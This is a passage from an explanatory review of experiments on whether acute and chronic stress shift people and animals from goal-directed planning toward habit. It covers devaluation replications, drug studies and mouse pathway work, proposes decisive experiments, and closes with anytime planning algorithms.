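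This cannot show whether stress makes people habitual. Suppose unstressed people choose the better symbol 75% of the time for a drink they still want and 50% for one they don't. If stress made everyone fully habitual, this 25-point difference would disappear. But if unstressed people choose both symbols 60% of the time, there is no difference for stress to remove, and the two groups will look the same whether or not stress makes people habitual. The data were about 37 times as likely in the first replication, and 156 times as likely in the second, if stress did not change the response to devaluation as if it did. These figures are strong evidence only that the groups behaved alike.

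Eating may not have made the drinks unpleasant enough. In the first replication, people still rated the drink that matched the food they had eaten at 76 to 79 out of 100, not reliably lower than the other drink. Their hunger had fallen from 57 to 8, so they may not have wanted much of either. This explanation fits the second replication less well, because people there liked the matching drink less than the other, by about half a standard deviation, but still did not choose differently.

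Schwabe and Wolf's unstressed students adjusted their choices, but larger groups following the same procedure did not. This weakens the original findings, because the procedure does not reliably produce the goal-directed behaviour that stress is supposed to disrupt.

### A drink that tastes bad

Buabang, Boddez and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress*, used the same task but made one drink taste bad by adding Tween 20, which is colourless and odourless. People tasted both drinks before the ice water or warm water, and three more times during the 20-minute wait that followed. On a scale of 0 to 100, their desire for the spoiled drink fell from 79 to 28, while desire for the other drink ended at 75.

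In the test, people chose the better symbol 62% of the time for the spoiled drink and 72% of the time for the other drink (p = .006). Stress did not detectably change this pattern (p = .33). Unlike the exact replications, this experiment could have revealed a shift toward habit, because people did respond to the devaluation.

The result counts against the idea that stress simply switches people to habit. A habit that links a symbol to a choice contains no information about the drink, so how bad the drink tastes should not affect the choice. The result is still consistent with a more moderate version of the idea, in which stressed people rely on habit unless the outcome is bad enough to justify the effort of overriding it.

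The experimenters chose a sample of 68 to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They excluded 90 of the 158 people who completed the experiment, under strict rules about liking the drinks and learning the task. They did not directly compare taste aversion with eating until full. Buabang and colleagues note that Schwabe and others reproduced the original effect in 2011 and prevented it with propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline.

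### Trained keys against requested colours

Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control after acute stress*, used a task that could measure the habit itself. People first learned to turn the background of a picture blue or orange by pressing one of two keys. For natural objects, such as a tree, the left key gave one colour and the right key the other, and this was reversed for artificial objects, such as scissors.

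Half the people then went through a stressful procedure, which was a mock interview in one experiment and mental arithmetic with a foot in ice water in the other. Ten minutes later, everyone began 784 rounds of habit training, 98 for each of eight pictures. One key was now correct for each picture, and pressing it either earned points worth money or avoided losing them. In the final test, points no longer counted and people had to produce a requested colour. On some rounds this required the key they had practised for that picture, and on others it required the other key.

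The training created habits. People made more errors and responded more slowly when the practised key was the wrong one (p < .001 for both). When they could press either key, they pressed the right-hand key 70% of the time if they had practised it for that picture and 64% of the time if they had practised the left-hand key. Stress had no detectable effect on the extra errors (p = .72) or the extra time (p = .70), and the data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The result was the same when the researchers compared only the 51 stressed people whose cortisol had clearly risen with the 58 unstressed people whose cortisol had not.

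Zwosta and colleagues report that their analysis of 129 people had more than 99% power to detect a medium-sized effect. For a small effect, they report 89% power for errors and more than 99% for response times. These figures overstate the experiment's sensitivity because they define effect size relative to the spread in people's overall scores, which was large. The test compares the two groups' interference scores, meaning how much worse each person did when the practised key was wrong. In standard deviations of these scores, the "small" effect is a difference of about 0.56 for errors and more than one for response times. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.2.

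The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a general effect as large as the one in the original food experiments, but weak evidence against a small one. It did not measure working memory, so it could not test whether stress affects only people with low working memory capacity. It tested whether people press a practised key by mistake, while the food experiments tested whether they pursue something they no longer want, and stress could affect one without affecting the other.

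### Tests that do not respond to practice

A valid test of habit should find more habit after more practice, as devaluation tests often do in rats. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce this effect in people. They knew of only one devaluation experiment that had found it in people, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009.

| Task | People | Practice compared | Did practice reduce sensitivity to devaluation? |
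|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 rounds per cue | Not detectably (p = .19) |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 rounds per cue | Not detectably (p = .062) |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 rounds per cue | Not detectably (p = .21) |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Not detectably |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Not detectably |

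The experiment with loud noises came closest, but the people with the most practice responded to devaluation about as well as those with the least. The snack experiments copied Tricomi and colleagues' task. In New York, the group with three days of practice averaged about 8,600 key presses, compared with 1,900 for the other group.

Tricomi's participants did the task in a brain scanner, and de Wit and colleagues suggest that the scanner's noise and possible stress may have helped habits form. However, *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a scanner in 2023 and found no effect of practice. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, neither five times as much training nor a distracting task during training increased habitual responding.

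Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, ran the snack task in four laboratories. Again, one day and three days of practice led to similar results. The researchers then sorted people by how much the devaluation had changed their behaviour, and found that most people in both groups had hardly changed. They concluded that the task creates habits within a day, which leaves little room for further practice to have an effect.

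They also found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of "affective stress" were more likely to keep pressing for the devalued snack. This link is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned these analyses. It also would not show that a stressful event makes someone more habitual, because it compares people who differ in how stressed they generally are, and they may differ in many other traits too.

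### Other reasons to keep responding

A person can keep working for a devalued reward without having a habit. To pass a devaluation test, they have to remember which action leads to which reward, understand that one reward has lost its value, and stop wanting it. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the sequence fails 27% of the time. If stress reduced each figure to 80%, the sequence would fail 49% of the time, and the experimenter would see much more apparent habit even though no habit existed.

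*The evaluation of devaluation* provides evidence that this happens in the snack task. The experimenters replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the pictures would now lose people money. One day and three days of practice again gave similar results. This time, 71 of the 107 people analysed clearly reduced their responses for the devalued picture. The other 36 reduced theirs less and also rated the devalued picture as less unpleasant than the first group did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the announcement.

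People for whom the devaluation worked better changed their behaviour more (a correlation of 0.32). The researchers found the same connection when they reanalysed data from the four-laboratory study (0.20) and Gera's experiment (0.28). These correlations explain only about 4% to 10% of the variation in how much people changed their behaviour. Ineffective devaluation therefore accounts for some, but perhaps not all, of the apparent habit, although imprecise ratings would make the connection look weaker than it is.

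Two other results from the money version contradict the conclusions of the four-laboratory study. A larger share of the group with more practice clearly responded to devaluation (40 of 52, compared with 31 of 55), which is hard to explain if everyone had already formed a strong habit on the first day. Affective stress also made no detectable difference (p = .40), although the two studies measured it with slightly different questionnaire items.

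Besides removing the reward's value, experimenters can test for habit by breaking the link between action and reward and seeing whether people continue to respond. Molinero and colleagues found that this test did not detect habits after three days of training either. They think habits had formed but the test was not sensitive enough, because measures of response time can detect habits after the same amount of practice.

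### What habit researchers reply

One answer to these failures from supporters of the distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour is that laboratory training is too short and concentrated. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar places, while participants in experiments practise intensively in an unfamiliar one. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

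Another answer is that people do form habits in the laboratory but can suppress them when they have time to think. The experiments that forced people to respond within a few hundred milliseconds support this. So does *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, in which people switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Those with more practice were more biased toward the behaviour they had practised most, but mainly when they responded within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely disappeared at two and a half to three seconds.

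If habits exist but tests without time pressure miss them, stress could still reveal them by weakening whatever suppresses them. Experiments that failed to create habits through practice are therefore not direct evidence against an effect of stress. But they make the positive results harder to interpret, because when practice does not change performance on a test, a stressed person who fails it has more likely lost some goal-directed control than gained a stronger habit. De Wit and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often fail devaluation tests.

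### How a planner can look like a cacher

The two-step task avoids some of these problems, because it needs neither a habit formed through long practice nor a devalued reward. It has problems of its own, though. As mentioned earlier, planning earns no more than caching in the original version. One reason is that the two spaceships are nearly equal in value. The difference in planned value between them is

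Q(A) − Q(B) = (0.7 − 0.3) × (V(red) − V(green))

where each V is the chance of a reward from the best alien on that planet. If these chances are 60% and 50%, the better spaceship pays off only 4 percentage points more often than the other. Someone who always picked it would earn about four more rewards over 201 rounds than someone who chose at random, and caching captures part of that small gain too.

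Kool and colleagues traced the lack of reward for planning in the original task to five features of its design. A low planning weight in that version is weak evidence that someone is unable to plan, because they may have noticed that planning makes no difference. If stressed people plan less in this task, they may be just as able to plan but less willing to make an effort that brings no reward.

A planner with a mistaken idea of the game can also look like someone who relies on cached values. Suppose a player wrongly believes that an unusual flight means the spaceships have swapped their usual destinations. The player picks spaceship A, lands unexpectedly on the green planet and gets a reward. A planner who understood the game would switch to B, because B usually goes to green. This player now expects A to go to green, so picks A again. If the green planet gives no reward, the player wants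 to go to the red planet, expects B to go there, and picks B.

This player plans every choice, but still repeats a choice after a reward and changes it after no reward, whether the flight was common or rare, as caching predicts. With the values and noise from the earlier example, a correct planner repeats a rewarded choice 60% of the time after a common flight and 40% after a rare one. A player with the mistaken belief repeats it 60% of the time after both. Someone who held the belief on half the rounds would repeat it 60% of the time after a common flight and 50% after a rare one, and would look like a mixture of planner and cacher.

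In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare found ample evidence in the behaviour of real players that people often misunderstand how the game works. Stress or cognitive load could make people more confused about the rules. That confusion would lower the planning weight even if people planned as much as before and never used a cached value.

### Learning without cached values

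Even when people do not plan, they may not be using cached values. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) re-examined the kind of task described earlier, in which people learn which key goes with which picture. She argued that the slow process working alongside working memory may not learn values. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a summary of a talk by Collins, this process strengthens links between pictures and responses regardless of the outcome.

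The two explanations differ most clearly after a mistake. Suppose the stored strength of a response is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. If the response earns nothing, the value rule and a simple repetition rule give

value: 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4

repetition: 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A cached value falls after a failure, while a link based on repetition grows stronger because the person has just made the response again.

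Repetition alone would be a poor way to learn, but working memory can guide it. If working memory leads someone to press the correct key 80% of the time, they repeat that key most, so it ends up with the strongest link. The result looks like learning from reward, although reward has influenced only working memory. In Collins's simulations, this combination behaves almost like a program that learns values. Researchers who do not measure working memory separately could therefore conclude that people have learned values when they haven't.

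Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion by a different method. They used artificial neural networks to identify what a model needs to predict people's choices in a large dataset on learning from reward. The successful models needed several flexible memory variables that kept a detailed record of the past. This is evidence against any model in which people gradually update a single number for each option, as in the caching rule.

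Both results weaken the common inference that people who, under load or stress, fall back on what they have learned are using cached values. If what they have learned is a link to a response, they are not acting on a stored estimate of how good the action is. But neither result shows that cached values never guide human choices. Both concern relatively simple learning tasks, while the two-step task and the three-stage game require people to credit a reward to an earlier choice.

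### Do stressed people want something else?

All the explanations so far assume that stressed people have the same goals as everyone else. Buabang and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Moors, Boddez and De Houwer in 2017, in which people have several goals at once and stress may change which of them matters most. For example, someone who has eaten plenty of chocolate pudding has satisfied the goal of tasting chocolate, but after a stressful experience they may still choose chocolate milk because they expect it to make them feel better. Their choice would then be goal-directed, but it would serve a goal that the experimenter had not devalued.

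This explains why stressed people kept choosing a drink after they had drunk their fill of it but avoided one that tasted bad, which would give them no comfort. Participants got no drinks during the final test, but nobody had told them they wouldn't, so they could still have been hoping for some.

Another version of the explanation is that trying to feel better leaves people with less time, attention and motivation for the task. Buabang and colleagues cite an experiment by Raio and colleagues (2020) in which impulsive people under stress were less sensitive to outcomes and responded faster. Stressed people may therefore put themselves under time pressure and so make more mistakes.

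Buabang and colleagues did not measure whether participants wanted comfort, and they acknowledge that they did not test this account directly. The account is also hard to disprove if researchers can always propose another hidden goal after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if the people who kept choosing a drink under stress were those who expected it to calm them. Comfort is also an unlikely explanation for the card game with aliens, where stressed players traded for a worthless picture of an object or scene. Either distraction or habit could explain those trades.

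### A more convincing test

An experiment that combined features of the existing ones could separate these explanations. Each person would practise some responses for several days and others only briefly. The experimenters would then make one reward cost money, and check that each participant understood this and knew which response led to which reward. They would randomly assign people to stress or a control procedure only after this check, so that stress could not affect the learning. The comparison would be informative only if unstressed people adjusted their responses to the devaluation, and found this harder after long practice.

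The test should require people to replace the old response with a different one at a fixed moment, because people can suppress a habit when they aren't rushed, and withholding a response may be easier than changing it. The earlier model of response preparation, with the same example numbers, shows why it helps to vary the time available. Stress could speed up the old response by 50 milliseconds, slow the new one by 50 milliseconds, or distract people so that they press one of the four keys at random on a tenth of rounds.

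| Effect of stress | Old key at 400 ms | Old key at 700 ms | Either of the other wrong keys at 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 16% | 0% |
| Faster habit | 65% | 16% | 0% |
| Slower goal-directed response | 57% | 25% | 0% |
| Distraction | 50% | 17% | 5% |

A stronger habit would mainly increase early errors, and weaker goal-directed control would mainly increase later ones. Distraction would make people press keys they had no reason to press. The experimenters could also ask people beforehand how much they expected each reward to comfort them, and include rewards that comfort nobody.

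The experiment would need far more people than most earlier experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups with 80% power takes about 350 people, and testing whether the effect depends on working memory or cortisol would take more. Several laboratories would probably have to share the work.

To find out whether stress increases reliance on cached values in particular, the experimenters would also have to vary how much each response had earned. Suppose people practise two responses equally often, one for a large reward and one for a small reward, and both rewards then become worthless. If people are acting on cached values, stress should increase persistence more for the response that used to earn the large reward. If they are only repeating what they have practised, stress should affect both responses equally.

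## Is the shift under stress a useful policy or a malfunction?

Stress makes at least some people less goal-directed, but researchers disagree about whether this helps them. Some consider the shift a useful policy, because a stressed animal has other uses for its time and working memory and so does better overall by relying on forms of control that use less of both. Others consider it a malfunction, in which chemicals released under stress stop the brain from planning properly, whether or not planning would have helped.

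Raising the rewards for planning helps to distinguish a useful policy from a malfunction, because stressed people should plan more if they were holding back but not if they are unable to plan.

But a useful policy doesn't have to respond to rewards in this way. Stress hormones might trigger the shift automatically, regardless of how much reward planning would bring at that moment, and evolution might have preserved this reaction because it usually helped. The shift would then be useful on average but harmful in some cases, and experimenters who studied only those cases would mistake it for a malfunction.

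### From stress hormones to habits

Goal-directed behaviour relies on the prefrontal cortex and the inner (dorsomedial) part of the striatum, while habits rely on the outer (dorsolateral) part. The hippocampus supports another flexible kind of control, which is finding the way with a mental map. The amygdala, which helps to detect threats, seems to tip the balance toward habits under stress. Vogel, Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Adaptation under Stress*, and Wirz, Bogdanov and Schwabe (2018), in *Habits under stress*, propose roughly this sequence:

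1. Within seconds, cells in the brainstem release noradrenaline, which draws attention to anything striking or threatening at the expense of deliberate control.
2. Within minutes, cortisol enters the brain and binds to *mineralocorticoid receptors* on the surface of cells, which respond quickly.
3. Within about 20 minutes, the amygdala's activity becomes more closely coupled with that of the striatum and less closely with that of the hippocampus. Drugs that block mineralocorticoid receptors prevent this change.
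4. After an hour or more, cortisol acts through *glucocorticoid receptors* to change the activity of genes, which probably helps the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus to regain control.

Researchers long overlooked the role of mineralocorticoid receptors in stress. The receptors inside cells bind cortisol so readily that they are largely occupied even at rest, but those on the cell surface bind it less readily, so a rise in cortisol can still activate them.

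Much of the evidence for this sequence comes from studies of how people and animals learn places and categories. Vogel and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody had directly tested whether mineralocorticoid receptors cause the shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour. In 2018, Wirz and colleagues wrote that the role of glucocorticoid receptors in the rapid effects of stress on habits was still unknown.

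Vogel and colleagues argue that stress redirects the brain's limited resources toward vigilance and simple responses while a danger lasts. They consider this shift highly adaptive under immediate threat, but less so if it persists or if someone has to make complex decisions.

Researchers who see the shift as a malfunction focus more on the prefrontal cortex. In 1998, Amy Arnsten and Patricia Goldman-Rakic reported that noise stress impaired monkeys' mental functions that depend on this region, apparently because of too much dopamine. In 2009, Arnsten reviewed the chemical pathways behind such impairments. Vogel and colleagues cite both papers and agree that stress impairs flexible thinking and multitasking shortly afterwards. They also accept that noradrenaline and dopamine help to shift control from the prefrontal cortex to the amygdala and striatum. The disagreement is therefore mainly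 about whether an animal is better off with the impairment.

Brain activity alone cannot show whether the shift under stress is a useful policy or a malfunction. The prefrontal cortex would be less active both in someone who could not plan and in someone who had stopped planning because it wasn't worthwhile.

### Causing and preventing the shift with drugs

If stress acts through its hormones, raising them with drugs should make people rely more on habit even without a stressful event. In *Concurrent Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Shifts Instrumental Behavior*, Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues (2010) gave people a placebo, a cortisol pill, yohimbine (a drug that raises noradrenaline in the brain), or both drugs. Forty-five minutes later, everyone started the chocolate milk and orange juice task from the earlier stress experiments. The analysis included 67 people, 15 to 19 per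 group.

All four groups learned equally well. After eating one food until full, people who had taken the placebo or only one drug chose the drink that matched that food less often than the other drink. People who had taken both drugs chose the two drinks about equally often, although they said they no longer wanted the matching one. The key test of whether the drugs' combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects was borderline (p ≈ .053).

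Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues (2011), in *Preventing the Stress-Induced Shift from Goal-Directed to Habit Action*, then tried to block the effect of real stress. They gave people a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, a beta-blocker that weakens the effects of noradrenaline. About 40 minutes later, people put a hand in ice water or warm water. Each of the four groups had 17 or 18 people. In the placebo group, stress removed the effect of devaluation on people's choices. Stressed people on propranolol still adjusted their choices, as unstressed people did. The drug did not lower their cortisol or make the ice water feel less stressful, so a milder experience cannot easily explain the result.

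The two studies suggest that high cortisol and noradrenaline together are enough to cause the shift, and that stress cannot cause it without noradrenaline. But both used a task in which larger groups of unstressed people later failed to respond to devaluation, so both results need repeating. The timing of the propranolol study is also a problem, because its final test began about 65 minutes after the ice water, when flexible control should have been returning. Stress may have affected what people learned during training, which started about 25 minutes after the ice water.

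In the pill experiment, people's behavior became habitual even though they faced no threat that would have made planning less worthwhile. This makes it less likely that the brain works out afresh each time whether to plan. A malfunction would explain the result, but so would an automatic rule that treats high levels of both hormones as a sign of danger, since the pills could trigger it when there was no danger. The hormones could also make planning feel more effortful, in which case people might still plan for a larger reward.

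A later brain-scanning study used the same drugs. *Stress and multiple memory systems* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2013) reports that the combination had no detectable effect on brain activity during learning, but made the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex less sensitive to the change in the food's value during the final test. Wirz and colleagues conclude that stress mainly impairs goal-directed control rather than strengthening habits.

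Other drug studies indicate that a general excess of noradrenaline is not enough to explain the shift. In *Dopaminergic and noradrenergic modulation of stress-induced alterations in brain activation*, 100 people took either a placebo or methylphenidate, which raises both dopamine and noradrenaline. The researchers expected the drug to make people rely more on habit and to change the effect of stress. Their preprint, *Dopaminergic modulation of stress-induced alterations*, reports that stress reduced goal-directed behaviour and that methylphenidate did not change this effect, although it did change the effect of stress on prefrontal activity. Yohimbine on its own also did not impair working memory in *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance*.

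Which hormone matters most may also depend on the task. *Examining the effect of stress on the flexible updating of avoidance responses* points out that cortisol predicts inflexible behaviour in several experiments with rewards, while noradrenaline seems more important when people must update what they have learned about threats.

### A switch that preserved performance

The strongest evidence that the shift can be useful comes from a mouse experiment in *Corticosteroids Operate as a Switch between Memory Systems* (Schwabe, Schächinger and colleagues, 2010). The experimenters put each mouse on a round board with 12 holes, one of which led to its home cage. That hole was always in the same place, with a bottle beside it, so a mouse could find it either by its position in the room (a spatial strategy) or by going to the bottle (a stimulus-response strategy). After six training runs, the experimenters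 moved the bottle to a hole on the opposite side and opened both holes. The hole a mouse left by showed which strategy it was using.

| Treatment 30 minutes before training | Mice | Used the spatial strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 100% |
| Injection of an inactive fluid, which is itself stressful | 12 | 58% |
| Ten minutes of restraint in a tube | 12 | 67% |
| Injection of corticosterone, the mouse equivalent of cortisol | 12 | 67% |

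Only four or five mice switched in each treated group. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives p = .04 for the mice given the inactive injection and p = .09 for each of the other two groups. Across the three groups, 13 of 36 treated mice switched, compared with none of the 12 untreated mice (p = .02). In a second experiment, three of the six mice given the inactive injection switched, compared with none of the six untreated mice.

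The injected mice that switched strategies performed better than those that didn't. Across both experiments, the eight that went to the bottle took an average of 17.7 seconds to leave the board and checked 2.1 holes, while the ten that kept using the spatial strategy took 29.8 seconds and checked 3.1 holes. The mice that switched did about as well as untreated mice.

This gives some support to both views. Stress seems to have impaired the spatial strategy, and the mice that switched to a simpler strategy avoided the effects of that impairment. So the switch could be a sensible response to a malfunction.

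However, the mice were not randomly assigned to strategies, so those that switched may have differed from the others in some way that also made them faster. The comparison also left out the mice that had been restrained or given corticosterone. Those mice were slower overall than untreated mice, even though a third of them switched.

The task also suited the simpler strategy. The bottle marked the exit throughout training, and the hole beside it was open in the final test, so going to the bottle never failed. Devaluation tests work against the simpler strategy, because they reward people and animals only for abandoning what they have learned. Neither kind of test can show how often the shift helps in ordinary life.

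Next, the experimenters fed 39 mice a drug that blocks mineralocorticoid receptors. A third of these mice had no other treatment, a third were restrained and a third received corticosterone. None of them switched, and all three groups took longer to find the exit than mice that had not received the drug. The drug slowed even the mice that were not under stress, which had no need to switch. It may therefore have impaired learning directly, so the results don't show that the other two groups did badly because they could not switch.

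In similar experiments, people learned to predict rain or sunshine from patterns of cards. Stress did not reduce the number of correct predictions, but stressed people knew less about the task afterwards and relied more on strategies that depend on the striatum. According to Vogel and colleagues, stressed people with more activity in the hippocampus performed worse, while the opposite was true of unstressed people. A drug that blocks mineralocorticoid receptors prevented the shift and made stressed people perform much worse.

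Wirz, Reuter and colleagues (2017), in *A Haplotype Associated with Enhanced Mineralocorticoid Receptor Expression Facilitates the Stress-Induced Shift*, gave the same kind of card task to groups of 252 and 128 people. The shift under stress was larger in people with gene variants that increase the number and activity of mineralocorticoid receptors. This is further evidence that the receptor contributes to the shift, but it doesn't show whether the shift benefits people.

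### Two weeks of mild stress

The experiments with ice water, pills and restraint involved a single stressful episode. The case for a malfunction is strongest for stress that continues for weeks, which can change what an animal learns long after each episode has ended.

Giovanniello, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit*, exposed mice to two stressors a day for 14 days, including damp bedding, a tilted cage, white noise and brief foot shocks. The stress was mild enough not to produce major signs of anxiety or depression. A day after the stress ended, the mice began four sessions of pressing a lever for food pellets. Stressed and unstressed mice learned to press equally well. After eating their fill of the pellets, the 22 unstressed mice pressed less, but the 25 stressed mice did not. In a separate experiment, stressed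 mice also kept pressing once pellets began to arrive just as often without a press.

The researchers then recorded activity in two pathways from the amygdala to the dorsomedial striatum. The pathway from the basolateral amygdala responded strongly to rewards in unstressed mice, but not in stressed ones. The pathway from the central amygdala responded little in unstressed mice, but became increasingly active in stressed mice as training went on.

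To test whether these changes caused the habits, the researchers switched the pathways on or off during training but not during the devaluation test.

| Pathway and change during training | Mice | Adjusted to devaluation afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Basolateral pathway inhibited | Unstressed | No |
| Basolateral pathway stimulated | Stressed | Yes |
| Central pathway inhibited | Stressed | Yes |
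| Central pathway stimulated | Unstressed | Yes |
| Central pathway stimulated | One stressor a day instead of two | No |

Without the stimulation, one stressor a day did not make mice rely on habit. The groups in these experiments had only 6 to 13 mice, but controlling the pathways with either light or a drug restored goal-directed choice in stressed mice.

Because the researchers changed activity only during training, the results show that stress affected what the mice learned. Stressed mice seem not to have learned properly that pressing the lever led to a particular food, so they could not use this knowledge later. A shortage of planning capacity at the moment of choice would instead have left their knowledge intact.

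It is hard to see how this loss helped the mice. The stress was over, there was no deadline, and knowing what the lever earned would have let them stop working for food they didn't want. Restoring this knowledge had no obvious drawback, though the researchers did not test for any, such as being slower to notice danger. Stimulating one pathway was enough to restore goal-directed choice, which suggests that stress had suppressed the ability to learn about outcomes without destroying it.

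Dias-Ferreira and colleagues found in 2009 that chronic, unpredictable stress made rats more habitual. Schwabe and Wolf report that the rats' brains also showed longer-lasting changes, with a smaller medial prefrontal cortex and a larger dorsolateral striatum, a region that supports habits. The shrinkage looks like damage, but damage alone would not explain the growth. The brain may have been adjusting to the likelihood that the stress would continue.

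Age may also matter. In *Regulation of actions and habits by ventral hippocampal trkB*, repeated doses of corticosterone made mice more habitual if they received them in adolescence, but not in adulthood, so several days of high corticosterone are not always enough to cause the shift toward habit.

The best evidence that the shift is useful comes from behaviour soon after a single stressful event, while the best evidence that it is a malfunction comes from weeks of stress. Both could be true, because a change that helps during a short emergency may do harm if it persists afterwards. The experiments also measured different things. On the hole board, stressed mice could still reach their goal by a simpler method, while the mice at the lever stopped adjusting their actions to the results.

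### Useful in which environment?

Krugers and Joëls (2025), in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*, argue that many effects of stress look harmful only because experimenters test animals in the wrong conditions. On their account, stress prepares an animal for the kind of environment its past experience predicts. These effects are useful while the prediction is right, but become a problem when the animal moves to an environment that requires more flexibility.

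For example, rodents whose mothers lick and groom them less than usual grow up with weaker *synaptic plasticity* in the hippocampus, so connections between its cells change less readily with experience. They also have poorer spatial memory in calm conditions. A dose of corticosterone restores their plasticity, but in the offspring of more attentive mothers it has no effect or makes plasticity worse. An experimenter who tested both groups only in calm conditions would conclude that the first group was just impaired.

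The same reasoning could apply to the stressed mice at the lever. They had spent two weeks exposed to unpleasant events they could not control. An animal that expects its actions to make little difference has less reason to learn exactly what each action achieves. However, cached values go out of date faster in an environment that changes unpredictably, which should favour planning. Whether a harsh environment favours habits may therefore depend on whether it is mainly uncontrollable or mainly changeable.

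Researchers could use this kind of argument to explain any result, since they can usually imagine an environment in which a given behaviour would have helped. To test the argument, they would have to specify the environment in advance. Krugers and Joëls also make an exception for severe trauma. They acknowledge that nearly all the evidence they review comes from males and that researchers have not firmly linked the changes in cells to changes in behaviour.

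An invented example shows how an automatic rule can be right on average and wrong in a particular case. Suppose that in a familiar emergency a quick, cached response earns 10 points and planning earns only 6, because it is slow. If circumstances have changed, the cached response earns nothing and planning earns 8. The average results are then:

| Emergencies in which circumstances have changed | Always use cached values | Always plan | Pick the better method each time |
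|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| One third | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

When change is rare, an animal that always uses cached values under stress does nearly as well as one that picks the better method each time, and it saves the effort of choosing. If circumstances have changed in more than a third of emergencies, always planning would work better. The same reaction could therefore help an animal escape a familiar predator but harm a person facing an unfamiliar crisis at work.

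### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test would be to raise the stakes under stress. Experimenters could randomly assign people to a stressful or a control procedure, then repeat the stakes experiment described earlier, using the version of the two-step task in which planning earns more. They could then see whether stressed people plan more on high-stakes rounds, as unstressed people did.

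If stressed people planned as much as unstressed people when the stakes were high, they must have kept the ability to plan and been using it less when the stakes were lower. If they still planned less, they might have lost the ability or be following an automatic rule. To tell which, experimenters would also have to prevent the shift and see whether people did better or worse without it.

| Explanation | Planning under stress when stakes are high | Effect of preventing the shift |
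|---|---|---|
| Flexible policy | Recovers | People gain little, or do worse |
| Automatic rule, useful on average | Does not recover | People do worse in familiar emergencies and better when circumstances have changed |
| Malfunction | Does not recover | People do better when planning pays, and no worse otherwise |

Propranolol prevented the shift in a task where sticking to a learned choice was always wrong, so preventing the shift was bound to look beneficial. A fairer experiment would add a task with a short deadline in which the practised response was still correct. It should also measure how quickly people notice a threat, because Vogel and colleagues' resource account implies that people who plan less under stress have more attention left for danger.

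High stakes could themselves cause stress, so experimenters would need to measure cortisol and heart rate on both kinds of round. They would also need to account for people who compensate for stress by working harder. Zwosta and colleagues suggest this extra effort may be one reason they found no shift toward habit. If so, stress might reduce planning only when the stakes are too low to justify the effort.

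With mice, experimenters could assign the strategy. On the hole board, they could train some stressed mice without the bottle and others with the bottle and a curtain hiding the room. If the second group performed better, differences between mice that switch strategies and mice that don't could not explain the simpler strategy's advantage.

For chronic stress, the experiment would have to include the environment the animal has come to expect. After two weeks of stressors, some mice would continue to face them and others would move to a safe cage. The researchers would stimulate the basolateral pathway in half of each group during training. If stimulation helped the mice in the safe cage but left the mice still under stress with less food or more injuries, the habits of the stressed mice would have suited their environment. If it helped both groups, the malfunction view would be much stronger.

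## What do planning programs do when computing time runs out?

Researchers can read a planning program's code to see whether planning has stopped and what has taken its place, whereas in people and animals they have to infer this from behaviour. A program has no stress hormones, so what it does when time runs out depends on how its designers built and trained it.

### Algorithms that always have an answer

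Many procedures produce nothing useful until they finish. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The time available varies because objects arrive irregularly and the belt can speed up. If an object comes too soon for a fixed-time procedure to finish, the robot has to use a default reaction or do nothing. Dean and Boddy proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any moment and return their best answer so far.

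A *performance profile* describes how good a procedure's answer is after each amount of computing time. Suppose a fixed-time procedure identifies 95% of objects correctly but needs 4 seconds to give any answer, while an anytime procedure gets 50% right after 1 second, 70% after 2 and 80% after 5. If there are 2 seconds for half the objects and 5 for the rest, the fixed-time procedure identifies 47.5% correctly and the anytime procedure 75%. If there were 5 seconds for every object, the fixed-time procedure would be better. Anytime algorithms are therefore most useful when the time available is hard to predict.

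The robot can also use the profiles to divide time between problems. In this example, the first second spent on a new object adds 50 percentage points, while a third second on an old one adds only a few, so the robot should turn to the new object if both have the same deadline. Dean and Boddy treat the time needed to make this decision as negligible, which avoids the regress that also arises in theories of human arbitration. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of dividing time among several anytime algorithms in one system, where the quality of one algorithm's answer can affect the next.

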